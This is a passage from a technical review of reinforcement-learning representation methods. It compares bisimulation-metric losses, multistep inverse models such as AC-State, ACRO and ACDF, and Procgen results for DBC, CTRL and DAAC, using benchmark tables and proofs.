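They trained for about two million steps, with 12 random seeds for state readings and five for images. The five metric methods were DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP and "DBC-normed". DBC-normed keeps the limit on representation size from Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong but omits their intrinsic rewards and inverse dynamics loss.

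The next table shows the published scores, averaged over tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. The third column is for runs with one colour photograph as the background throughout, and the last is for runs with 32 noise variables that have a standard deviation of 8.

| Method | Images, plain background (14 tasks) | Images, colour photograph (14 tasks) | State readings, heavy noise (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
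| SAC | 675 | 597 | 502 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 623 | 506 |
| DBC | 513 | 444 | 304 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 543 | 642 |
| MICo | 707 | 675 | 552 |
| RAP | 801 | 706 | 469 |
| SimSR | 675 | 625 | 843 |

DBC has the lowest average in every column, and Luo and colleagues found it the worst method overall. Their implementation gives it the same reward-prediction and self-prediction losses as DeepMDP, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the metric loss. Adding that loss lowered the average by 179 to 202 points. MICo adds a metric loss to SAC but no prediction losses, and it scored 32 to 78 points higher than SAC. A metric loss can therefore be better than no auxiliary loss, but these smaller gains are uncertain because the image tasks had so few seeds. On Point Mass Easy with a plain background, the 95% intervals for six of the seven methods extend about 500 points either way.

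SAC and DeepMDP score close to most of the metric methods on images. They look much weaker on state readings with heavy noise, where SimSR leads by about 200 points.

Much of RAP's lead on images comes from one task, Reacher Easy, where RAP scored 930 on a plain background and the next best method, SAC, scored 606. Without that task, RAP's lead over MICo on plain backgrounds shrinks from 94 points to about 45. On colour photographs, MICo moves ahead of RAP, 709 to 688.

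It is also doubtful that the metric explains RAP's success. Luo and colleagues used the settings in RAP's published code, which multiply the angular part of the distance by one millionth, and they remark that this almost disables metric learning. RAP's success could also come from its representation, which is twice as wide as most of the others, its different learning rate, or the extra reward model that trains its encoder.

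Each method mostly kept its original settings instead of being tuned again. MICo's network size and reward scale were changed to match the other methods, which may have reduced its performance somewhat. The settings came from work on images, so the results on state readings partly measure how well those settings transfer.

The metric methods also take longer to train. On images, one DeepMDP update took 1.44 times as long as one SAC update, while the ratio was 1.53 for MICo, 1.75 for SimSR, 2.03 for DBC and 2.20 for RAP.

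### Which backgrounds are hard

The usual test for metric methods plays grayscale videos behind the robot. Luo and colleagues found that these videos were not much harder than a plain background for SAC or DeepMDP, even though the background fills 93% to nearly 100% of the picture. But DBC struggled with them. Its score on Walker Walk fell from 659 on a plain background to 147, while DeepMDP's fell from 956 to 869. The hardest setting was independent random noise in every background pixel.

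When the test videos differed from the training videos, SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive. SAC lost little return on unseen grayscale videos, while unseen colour videos caused a larger drop. A metric therefore has little room to help in the grayscale setting, which researchers most often use to justify metrics.

All methods generalized badly from one still background photograph to another. This is unsurprising because the background never changed during training, so training would not have penalized an encoder for memorizing the photograph and relying on it.

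### The denoising factor

A high return doesn't show that the encoder has filtered out the noise. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the filtering directly. They take an observation $x$ that the agent encounters and create another, $x_+$, with the same task-relevant state and different noise. They also draw an independent observation, $x_-$, which will usually show a different state. Let Pos be the average distance between the representations of $x$ and $x_+$, and Neg the average distance between those of $x$ and $x_-$. The denoising factor is

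$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}.$$

The factor lies between −1 and 1. Suppose changing the wall behind the robot moves the representation by 0.5 on average, while two independent observations are 1.5 apart. The factor is then $(1.5-0.5)/(1.5+0.5) = 0.5$. If the encoder ignored the wall entirely, Pos would be 0 and the factor would be 1. Doubling every distance changes nothing, so scaling up the representation can't raise the factor.

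The factor is a weaker test of what the encoder keeps. Luo and colleagues intend it to reward retaining essential information as well as removing noise, and an oracle encoder does score 1. But a cart-pole encoder that stores only the cart's position also scores 1, because its output changes with the position and never with the noise. The factor is useful for detecting leftover noise, but the return is still needed to show whether the representation is sufficient for the task.

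### Layer normalization

Normalization was one possible cause of SimSR's success on noisy state readings. SimSR scales every representation to length 1, while the other state encoders had no normalization except DBC-normed's size limit. To check this, Luo and colleagues added layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. They tested it on six tasks with the heavy noise from the earlier table.

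| Method | Six-task average without | Six-task average with | Finger Turn Hard without | Finger Turn Hard with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 | 178 | 496 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 | 168 | 926 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 | 98 | 96 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 | 415 | 473 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 | 207 | 335 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 | 111 | 201 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 | 885 | 917 |

DeepMDP gained far more from normalization than any other method and reached SimSR's level without a metric. SimSR gained almost nothing, presumably because it already normalized its representation. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance fell sharply. Normalization and self-prediction together seem to account for most of SimSR's performance on these tasks.

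This also helps explain why DeepMDP looked better on images than on state readings, since its image encoder already included layer normalization. Removing layer normalization from the image encoders substantially reduced every method's performance.

A harder version of the noise test mixed the state and noise using a random matrix, so every reading contained some of both. All methods lost performance as the noise grew, even with layer normalization, but DeepMDP and SimSR held up better than the rest.

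### Training an encoder on the metric alone

In a normal agent, the critic, the prediction losses and the metric all shape the same encoder. A better policy also visits different states, which changes the observations used to compute the denoising factor. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder. A SAC agent with layer normalization collected the data using its own encoder. The second encoder learned from the same data but never influenced the agent, so each loss was tested on comparable observations.

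An encoder trained only on a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction improved the denoising factor only slightly. Layer normalization helped the self-prediction encoder substantially and the metric encoders modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help further.

The strong result for self-prediction alone appears to conflict with the collapse that Tomar and colleagues saw when they removed reward prediction. The difference may come from how the prediction targets are computed. Luo and colleagues compute them with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and block the gradient, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by directly moving the target towards the prediction. Tomar and colleagues' published loss shows no such block. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because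 the two studies also used different observations.

The choice of noise may also favour self-prediction. The main version of the isolated test used six tasks with state readings and noise drawn independently at every step. Self-prediction does not need to encode such noise, because the noise does not help predict the next state. An accurate bisimulation metric should have a clearer advantage with video distractors, which are predictable from one frame to the next, because it ignores predictable distractors too. The test is strong evidence that current metric losses add little under independent noise, but weaker evidence about moving backgrounds.

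### How augmentation compares with learned metrics

Neither study compares augmentation with a metric on equal terms. Luo and colleagues included no augmentation method, and Tomar and colleagues did not run DBC. The nine-task comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues comes closer, because DrQ-v2 already uses augmentation. Adding the original metrics lowered DrQ-v2's average score and adding the revised ones raised it, so augmentation and a metric can work together on clean images.

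Prediction losses do not replace augmentation on clean images either. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study of six control tasks and Atari games in which a loss similar to self-prediction helped the agent, but less than augmentation did.

With distractors, the result depends on whether they appear during training. The common DMControl Generalization Benchmark trains agents on a plain background and tests them with random colours or videos. Because the background doesn't vary during training, a metric can't learn to ignore background differences. SVEA creates such differences artificially, so this benchmark suits it. When videos already play during training, as in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the agent can learn from the real variation, and the designer's guess about what will vary is less valuable.

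VIBES is the strongest recent case for a bisimulation-based method. It beat CURL by a wide margin without using augmentation, but CURL combines cropping with a contrastive loss, so the result does not show how well cropping alone would perform.

Methods that seek invariance across labelled environments have even less supporting evidence. Han and colleagues' method outperformed augmentation baselines, but it requires replaying the same actions in every training environment. Augmentation needs only one environment and a correct guess about what may change.

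## Multistep inverse models that ignore exogenous noise

Bisimulation metrics and reward prediction give an encoder little to learn from until the agent finds some reward. An inverse model can train the encoder without reward. It predicts the agent's action from the observation just before that action and a later observation, and the encoder learns whatever makes this prediction possible. The later observation is the next one in a one-step inverse model and $k$ steps later in a multistep model, which predicts only the first of the $k$ actions.

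### Why the noise cancels

Suppose the policy $\pi$ that collects data in an exogenous block MDP depends only on the task-relevant state $s$ and ignores the noise $\xi$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the first action was $a$, where $x$ is the present observation and $x'$ the one $k$ steps later:

$$P(a \mid x,x',k) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,k)\,P(\xi' \mid \xi,k)\,q(x' \mid s',\xi')}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b,k)\,P(\xi' \mid \xi,k)\,q(x' \mid s',\xi')} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,k)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b,k)}.$$

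The two factors that involve the noise are the same for every action, so they cancel, however predictable the noise is. Encoding a background video therefore doesn't help an inverse model predict the robot's actions, although it can help with self-prediction.

The condition on the policy is essential. If the robot walks left whenever the video is bright, brightness predicts the action, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tests this with datasets from policies that depend on the noise to different degrees. AC-State, a multistep method described below, failed to remove the noise when the data-collecting policy used it. A uniformly random policy meets the condition. An agent that collects data while its encoder is still learning may violate it, because its policy can react to a background that the encoder does not yet filter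 out.

### A corridor with five cells

Besides ignoring noise, the encoder has to keep everything the agent needs. Suppose the corridor has five cells, numbered from the left. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right, but it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. An encoder labels cells 1 to 5 as A, B, C, A, B.

With these three labels, a one-step inverse model makes no mistakes. A move from A to B is always "right", whether the robot went from cell 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5, and a move from B to A is always "left". The robot stays in A only at the left wall and in B only at the right wall, and each move into or out of C also corresponds to only one action. No encoder with fewer labels can do this, so a method that looks for the smallest adequate encoder will merge cell 1 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 5.

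The mistake shows up in a two-step model. From cell 2, two steps left end in cell 1, because the second one hits the wall, and two steps right end in cell 4. If cells 1 and 4 both have the label A, the model can't determine which way the robot went first. Starting from cell 4 separates cells 2 and 5 in the same way. Training on one and two steps together forces all five cells to have different labels.

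### PPE: predicting the path

Efroni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, called PPE, for predictive path elimination. A path here is a fixed sequence of actions that the robot follows without looking. Every episode starts in nearly the same task-relevant state. For each time step, PPE builds a list of paths that together reach every state the robot could be in by then. It extends the list as follows:

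1. Append every possible action to every path on the list.
2. Repeatedly pick one of the longer paths at random, follow it and store the final image.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the final image which path the robot took.
4. Compare the probabilities that the classifier gives to each pair of paths, and delete one of the pair if they are almost equal on average.

Four paths of two actions start from cell 3 of the corridor. "Left, right" and "right, left" both return to cell 3, so a perfect classifier always gives them equal probabilities and PPE deletes one. "Left, left" and "right, right" end in different cells. For $n$ paths with different endpoints, the average gap between two of their probabilities is $2/n$, here 0.5. PPE deletes a path if the gap is at most $5/(8n)$, here about 0.16.

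With $S$ task-relevant states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, PPE succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of episodes of order

$$S^2A^2H\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,SAH}{\delta},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of classifiers it can choose from. Neither the number of possible images nor the number of noise states appears in this expression. The guarantee requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the ideal classifiers. It also requires almost deterministic movement, since the transition probabilities from any state may differ from those of a deterministic model by at most $1/(4SH)$ in total. With 100 states and 20 steps this is one part in 8,000, so a robot whose wheels slip once in a hundred steps falls outside the theorem.

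The main experiment used a combination lock with ten actions per step, where only one long sequence of actions earns the full reward. The observations mixed the state with bits that occasionally flipped on their own. Efroni and colleagues counted the episodes each method needed to reach half the optimal return, and took the median of five runs with a limit of 500,000 episodes. PPE solved locks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved the two shortest. Plain PPO, a contrastive method, a one-step inverse model and a bisimulation method solved none of them. The lock is deterministic, which suits PPE's assumptions, and it almost never gives a reward, which leaves a bisimulation loss with little information to learn from.

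In a 7 by 7 grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, PPE merged no paths that led to different states once it had 200,000 episodes per time step. That is a lot of data for a world with at most 196 task-relevant states.

### AC-State: the smallest encoder that predicts actions

PPE has to return to the same start for each episode, and it learns a separate decoder for each time step. *Agent control-endogenous state*, or AC-State, needs neither. Lamb, Islam and colleagues introduced it in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. It learns one encoder from a single continuous recording by minimizing

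$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{t,k}\big[-\log P\big(a_t \mid \phi(x_t),\phi(x_{t+k});k\big)\big],$$

with $k$ drawn uniformly from 1 to a maximum horizon $K$.

An encoder that copied the entire image would also minimize this loss, since keeping the noise neither helps nor hurts the prediction. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest loss. In practice, it uses a bottleneck that adds Gaussian noise to the representation to limit how much information it carries. The bottleneck also applies vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, so only finitely many outputs are possible.

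By the theorem, this smallest encoder recovers, with unlimited data, exactly the part of the state that the agent controls or that affects its control. The theorem assumes that this part takes finitely many values and changes deterministically, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps. The data-collecting policy must ignore the noise and try every action in every state. Lamb and colleagues point out that the limit $D$ excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot damaging itself, and that a finite state excludes continuous control.

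The main test of AC-State used a real robot arm that moved at random between nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 samples. A television, flashing lights, bobbing toy birds and passing people supplied the noise. A separate network then predicted the arm's true position from each method's representation. Its accuracy was 99.83% with AC-State, 86.75% with a one-step inverse model, and at most 33.05% with contrastive, reconstruction and forward-prediction methods. The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row, which are far apart but have similar surroundings, an error that closely matches the theory.

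In a simulated maze, AC-State also guided exploration. A third of all actions sent the agent back to the start, so an agent acting at random stayed near the first room. AC-State took one random action, then planned a route to a rarely visited state. It trained the inverse model to predict only the random action, because the choice of that action could not depend on the noise. It found all 68 states within 25,000 steps, while agents using the other representations found at most 25. By then, AC-State's encoder used between 77 and 79 distinct outputs, still slightly more than necessary.

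### ACRO: continuous states and fixed datasets

*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to continuous control from recorded data. Its version, ACRO, trains an encoder with the multistep loss, freezes it, and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the encoder's output.

Once the encoder is trained, offline algorithms repeatedly replace a value estimate with the reward plus the best value at the next state. Convergence proofs commonly require Bellman completeness, meaning that if the old estimate is a function of the representation, the new one is too. An ideal encoder that keeps only $s$ satisfies this, because the reward and the next $s$ depend only on $s$ and the action. Islam and colleagues prove that including exogenous noise in the representation can break it. Suppose the encoder also keeps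 the brightness of the wall video but not the frame number. Updating a value estimate that uses brightness then requires the next frame's brightness, which the current brightness doesn't determine.

However, ACRO has no bottleneck, so its loss doesn't rule out an encoder that keeps noise. Any filtering has to come from how gradient descent trains the network, since encoding a feature that doesn't predict actions doesn't lower the loss.

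ACRO had the best score on 11 of 12 datasets, four for each of three control tasks with plain backgrounds. It averaged 416, compared with 364 for an agent that learned its encoder through the critic with image augmentation and 288 for a one-step inverse model. Islam and colleagues then added photographs, videos and, in one case, eight other agents that moved independently. They report that ACRO still outperformed the other methods in all these settings, although changing the background video every episode lowered most methods' scores, including ACRO's.

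An ablation complicates the case for long horizons. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations over five runs. Islam and colleagues drew $k$ from 1 to 15 for ACRO.

| Training objective | Random data | Mixed data from a learning agent | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 82.9 ± 5.5 | 228.8 ± 50.1 | 525.8 ± 89.0 |
| One-step inverse ($k=1$) | 94.7 ± 7.9 | 241.0 ± 9.9 | 187.5 ± 33.8 |
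| Action from present image only | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 229.4 ± 64.7 | 496.8 ± 100.2 |
| ACRO with $k$ as an input | 43.1 ± 49.5 | 251.8 ± 15.3 | 302.2 ± 29.1 |

ACRO's advantage is that it does reasonably well on all three datasets, though it never clearly beats both of the simpler objectives. On random data the one-step model is at least as good, and on expert data behaviour cloning, which predicts the action from the present image, is enough. Giving the model the value of $k$, as AC-State does, made results worse on the random and expert data.

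Long horizons work poorly with random data because later actions obscure the first one. In an endless corridor, a one-step model can always identify a random action, but the best possible guess at the first of 15 random actions, given where the robot ended up, is right only about 60% of the time.

### Where AC-State's theorem fails

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found two errors in the theory behind AC-State. Both concern pairs of states that the loss never requires the encoder to distinguish.

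In the five-cell corridor, the inverse model could distinguish cells 1 and 4 because the robot could reach both from cell 2 in exactly two steps. Levine and colleagues define the witness distance of two states as the smallest $k$ for which both can be reached from a single state in exactly $k$ steps. The original proof assumes that this distance never exceeds $D$, the longest of the shortest routes between states. Levine and colleagues give a four-state example with $D=3$ in which two states have a witness distance of 4, so training with horizons up to 3 merges them. They prove that a finite witness distance can't exceed $2D^2+D$, and that some environments require horizons of about $D^2/2$. For $D=10$, the safe horizon is therefore 210 steps instead of 10, and the state reached after 210 steps contains hardly any information about a random first action.

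The witness distance can also be infinite. Suppose a robot at a junction chooses between a left loop and a right loop. Whatever it does next, it spends one step in each of the loop's two cells and then returns to the junction. Since the model is given $k$, it can predict the first action from the loop alone, so AC-State merges the two cells of each loop. An agent using this encoder can't predict whether its next step will lead back to the junction.

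The fix, called ACDF, adds a forward loss, which is a self-prediction loss for discrete states. Merging the loop cells raises this loss, because their shared label is sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the junction. The inverse loss rules out the constant encoder, which would otherwise minimize the forward loss. Levine and colleagues prove that every encoder that minimizes the combined loss with a long enough horizon is correct. They still assume deterministic movement and a data policy that ignores the noise.

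In a maze with image observations and periodic movement, AC-State learned an encoder good enough for planning in 1 of 20 runs, and ACDF did so in 19 of 20. Both succeeded in all 20 runs of the ordinary maze. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as "edge cases" in some sense, because AC-State with a horizon of $D$ should work if the agent can stay put in even one state. The five-cell corridor has two such states, one at each end wall.

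### Action-bisimulation: a recursion in place of a horizon

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, avoid choosing $k$. They first train a one-step inverse model with an encoder $\psi$, adding a penalty on the size of its output so that it keeps as little as possible. They then put $\psi$ where a bisimulation metric has the reward:

$$d(i,j) = (1-c)\,\|\psi(i)-\psi(j)\|_1 + c\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid i,a),P(\cdot \mid j,a);d\big)\big].$$

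The expectation is over uniformly random actions, so the distance does not depend on a reward or the agent's current policy. A second encoder learns to match this distance, much as in DBC.

The recursion corrects the one-step model's mistake in the five-cell corridor. Cells 1 and 4 have the same label, but a step left from cell 1 stays in cell 1, while a step left from cell 4 leads to cell 3, which has a different label from cell 1. If different labels are one unit apart and $c=0.5$, the distance between cells 1 and 4 is at least 0.125. The factor $c$ gradually reduces the effect of differences that appear after more steps, whereas a fixed horizon ignores any that appear beyond it.

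Rudolph and colleagues prove that the distance has a unique solution. They also prove that the encoder retains no information about uncontrollable features if the data is random and $\psi$ keeps only the minimum needed to predict actions. They don't prove that the encoder retains all controllable features. In a grid world, the one-step encoder responded only to obstacles right next to the agent, while the action-bisimulation encoder also responded to more distant obstacles that the agent could reach.

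Each encoder was first trained on random data and then adjusted further by reinforcement learning. Action-bisimulation learned faster than the alternatives in the navigation tasks, and its lead grew when videos played in the background. The final scores without videos look less impressive over five runs. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | 2D grid navigation | Point-mass maze | Habitat (scanned buildings) |
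|---|---|---|---|
| Action-bisimulation | −14.3 ± 0.5 | −30.8 ± 3.7 | 0.775 ± 0.005 |
| One-step inverse | −12.6 ± 2.0 | −29.7 ± 3.9 | 0.772 ± 0.163 |
| ACRO | −49.4 ± 0.3 | −127.9 ± 0.6 | 0.737 ± 0.007 |
| No pretraining | −14.5 ± 1.6 | −128.4 ± 0.1 | 0.728 ± 0.029 |

A one-step model eventually matches action-bisimulation on all three tasks, so the recursion mainly saves training time. ACRO's poor results are consistent with long horizons working poorly on random data.

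### Inverse losses in recent world models

Work from 2026 mostly uses inverse models as one loss among several in a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), many effective world models leave out inverse dynamics, and others use it only as a light regularizer. *EnvRL* (2026) combines a one-step inverse loss with a next-state prediction loss.

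Two projects change the inverse loss in models that predict future representations instead of future images. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reconstructs the entire sequence of actions from the first and last representations, to preserve the unstable directions of a system's motion. Islam and colleagues predicted only the first action because it is easier to learn. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse loss to divide the representation into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports better robustness than with a standard inverse loss. The uncontrollable part can represent things the agent can't influence, which AC-State would discard.

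### The cost of ignoring the reward

An inverse model keeps features tied to the agent's control, which may not be the features that matter for the task. In a small test by Islam and colleagues, an agent could push or pull a block that had no effect on its own movement. ACRO's encoder kept the block's position, which is wasteful unless the task is to move the block. Ten irrelevant light switches within a robot's reach would multiply the number of states by 1,024, and AC-State's guarantee requires the encoder to distinguish all of those states.

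The opposite error, discarding information the task needs, is more serious. A traffic light changes on its own and doesn't affect how a car responds to its controls, so an inverse model trained on random driving can discard it without predicting actions any worse. If the reward penalizes driving through a red light, a policy that receives only the encoder's output can't learn to stop. Training on recordings of careful drivers would solve this problem, because their braking depends on the light. But those drivers violate the condition that the data policy ignores everything exogenous. If they also slow down to look at billboards, encoding the billboards helps predict their actions too.

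The same applies to the marker in the corridor, if the robot can walk over it without moving it. The end wall stops the robot, so the encoder keeps the robot's distance from the wall, but nothing about the marker helps predict an action. An agent with this encoder frozen could still earn full reward in training corridors where the marker is always at the end, but it would have no way to find the marker anywhere else. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their method drops uncontrollable goals, so they let the reward adjust the encoder afterwards.

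When movement is periodic, a multistep inverse model can discard information that the agent needs. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the failure of one-step models with a ring of six cells, on which the robot must move one cell forwards or backwards at each step and the encoder merges opposite cells. A multistep model that takes $k$ as an input doesn't predict actions any better if these cells are separated, because $k$ already determines whether the robot's cell number has changed between odd and even. ACDF's forward loss doesn't help, since the merged cells form a smaller ring with perfectly predictable moves. The smaller ring is a correct representation by Levine and colleagues' definition, because the cell number alternates between odd and even whatever the robot does, which makes this feature exogenous. If the reward is in cell 1, however, the agent has to distinguish cell 1 from cell 4.

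A one-step inverse model can also learn a shortcut if a corner of the screen displays the last action, because its encoder can capture that display and ignore everything else. Action-bisimulation has the same problem because it builds on a one-step model. A multistep model has to predict an earlier action than the one displayed in the later image, so it avoids the problem unless the screen lists all recent actions.

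## Results on procedurally generated games

Most of the control benchmarks show a familiar robot against an unfamiliar background. In a new level of a video game, the walls, enemies and goal can also be in different places, so learning to ignore the background solves only part of the problem. Adding a bisimulation loss to PPO has usually made it perform worse on these games.

### The Procgen benchmark

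Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released Procgen in 2019. It is a set of 16 games with levels generated from random seeds. In CoinRun the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, in Maze it looks for a piece of cheese, and in Heist it collects keys that open coloured locks. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses from 15 actions. In the usual "easy" setting, it trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, and its score is its average return on other levels of that game.

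Returns have a different scale in each game, so Cobbe and colleagues normalize a return $R$ as

$$\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is roughly what an agent can earn without seeing the screen and $R_{\max}$ is close to the best possible return. In Maze these are 5 and 10. The cheese is worth 10 points, so an agent that solves 83% of the mazes averages 8.3 and has a normalized score of 0.66. Many papers instead divide each return by PPO's return in the same game, which can make small gains look large. In BigFish, where $R_{\min}$ is 1 and $R_{\max}$ is 40, raising the return from 2.3 to 4.7 doubles it but adds only 0.06 on the original scale.

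In exogenous block MDP terms, a new Procgen level changes both the noise $\xi$ (the scenery and the characters' colours) and the task-relevant state $s$ (the layout). Even with an oracle encoder, the policy would have to act in layouts it had never seen.

Each seed always produces the same layout and scenery, so with only 200 training levels, the agent can use the scenery to recognize the level and decide what to do next. This stops working on new levels, so the scenery is a spurious feature rather than just a distractor. An exact bisimulation metric would ignore it, as it would the lamp in the corridor, but the agent can't easily learn to do so because it rarely sees the same layout with two different backgrounds.

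### PPO with a bisimulation loss

Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL*. They combined PPO separately with DBC, policy similarity embeddings (PSE) and CURL, and trained each agent on 200 levels for 8 million steps. PSE compares actions supplied by a policy, so they tried both a random policy and a pretrained one. They also ran their own method, CTRL, and DAAC, which uses separate networks for the policy and the value function. The table gives average returns on unseen levels over ten seeds. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

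| Game | PPO | DBC | PSE (random) | PSE (pretrained) | DAAC | CURL | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| BossFight | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| CaveFlyer | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Chaser | 7.2 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Climber | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| CoinRun | 8.3 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
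| Dodgeball | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| FruitBot | 12.4 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Heist | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Leaper | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Maze | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Miner | 8.7 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Ninja | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
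| Plunder | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| StarPilot | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Average ratio to PPO | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Games above PPO | n/a | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

DBC scored below PPO in 15 of the 16 games. The difference was small in BossFight and CoinRun, but in FruitBot and Miner it was many times the spread between seeds. DBC beat PPO only in Heist, where $R_{\min}$ is 3.5, so neither agent had learned much. PSE scored even lower on average, although the version with a random policy had the highest score in Chaser.

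Mazoure and colleagues suggest that encoding relations based on reward may make an agent overfit to accidental correlations between images and rewards. Another possible cause of DBC's losses is rare rewards, which shrink the bisimulation distances and can make the encoder collapse. Rare rewards can't explain all of the losses, because FruitBot and Miner reward the agent often, and DBC lost little in CoinRun and Maze, where the only reward comes at the end.

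The table measures learning speed as well as generalization. Mazoure and colleagues chose 8 million steps to show which methods generalize quickly, and at that point DAAC, which they describe as the state of the art, was no better than PPO on average. The comparison includes test returns but not training returns, so DBC may have overfitted to its 200 training levels or may have learned slowly. Mazoure and colleagues also trained for the full 25 million steps but published those results only as a figure.

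### Why CTRL did better

CTRL also tries to give behaviourally similar situations similar representations, but it does not use rewards to decide what is similar. It processes each batch of trajectories as follows:

1. It samples two time steps from each trajectory and combines the encoded images with the actions taken.
2. It assigns the results to 200 clusters and trains the encoder so that two versions of the same trajectory get the same assignment.
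3. It trains the encoder so that each trajectory's representation predicts those of trajectories in the three nearest clusters.
4. PPO then updates the policy on top of the encoder, without changing the encoder.

CTRL's average return is 18% above PPO's, but most of this gain comes from BigFish, BossFight and StarPilot. The gain on the other 13 games is about 5%. The average gain across all 16 games falls to 4% without the clustering loss and to 6% without the loss for prediction across clusters.

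The last step protects the encoder from overfitting to the reward, which alone could explain the gain. To test this, Mazoure and colleagues separated the encoder from the PPO loss in DRIML and SPR, two older methods that predict future representations. DRIML did no better on average, and SPR improved almost entirely because of BossFight, so keeping reward out of the encoder doesn't reliably help.

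They also argue that CTRL's clustering amounts to a reward-free bisimulation metric. Their informal proposition assumes that every reward is zero. Under the standard definition, all states are then bisimilar and every distance is 0, so the clusters must get their structure from somewhere other than bisimulation. The connection is an analogy, and CTRL's scores are not evidence for a metric built on rewards. (The version that Mazoure and colleagues consider closest to bisimulation samples two consecutive time steps. They say it earned less than the standard version, but by their published scores its average gain over PPO was 17%, practically the same.)

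### Separating the policy from the value function

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Raileanu and Fergus introduced DAAC and an extension, IDAAC, which adds an invariance loss. Both methods build on the premise that predicting value can require more information about a level than choosing an action does.

Suppose two levels of a platform game open with the same ledge, and the agent should jump in both. The coin is 50 steps away in one level and 100 in the other. With a reward of 10 and $\gamma=0.999$, the values are about 9.5 and 9.0. If the coin is off the screen, the network can predict these values only by recognizing the level, perhaps from its scenery. When the policy shares an encoder with the value function, it also receives the features that identify the level.

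DAAC therefore trains separate policy and value networks. The policy network also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantage depends less on the level's length than the value does.

IDAAC adds an adversary that receives the policy's representations of two observations from one trajectory and predicts which came first. The encoder learns to make these predictions as uncertain as possible, which removes features that reveal how far the episode has progressed. MISA's adversary is similar but predicts the training environment. IDAAC needs no environment labels because its labels come from the order of the observations.

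A bisimulation metric can't discard this information. Its distances bound differences in value, so it has to separate two images whose values differ, even if the best action is the same in both. IDAAC gives up that bound to make the policy's representation less specific to each level.

Removing information about time from a representation can also remove information that the policy needs. In Heist, the keys that the agent has collected show how far it has progressed, but the policy needs to know which keys it has. One loss then trains the encoder to discard this information while another trains it to keep it. This may be one reason IDAAC helps little in Heist, although nobody seems to have tested this.

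### MICo on the actor or the critic

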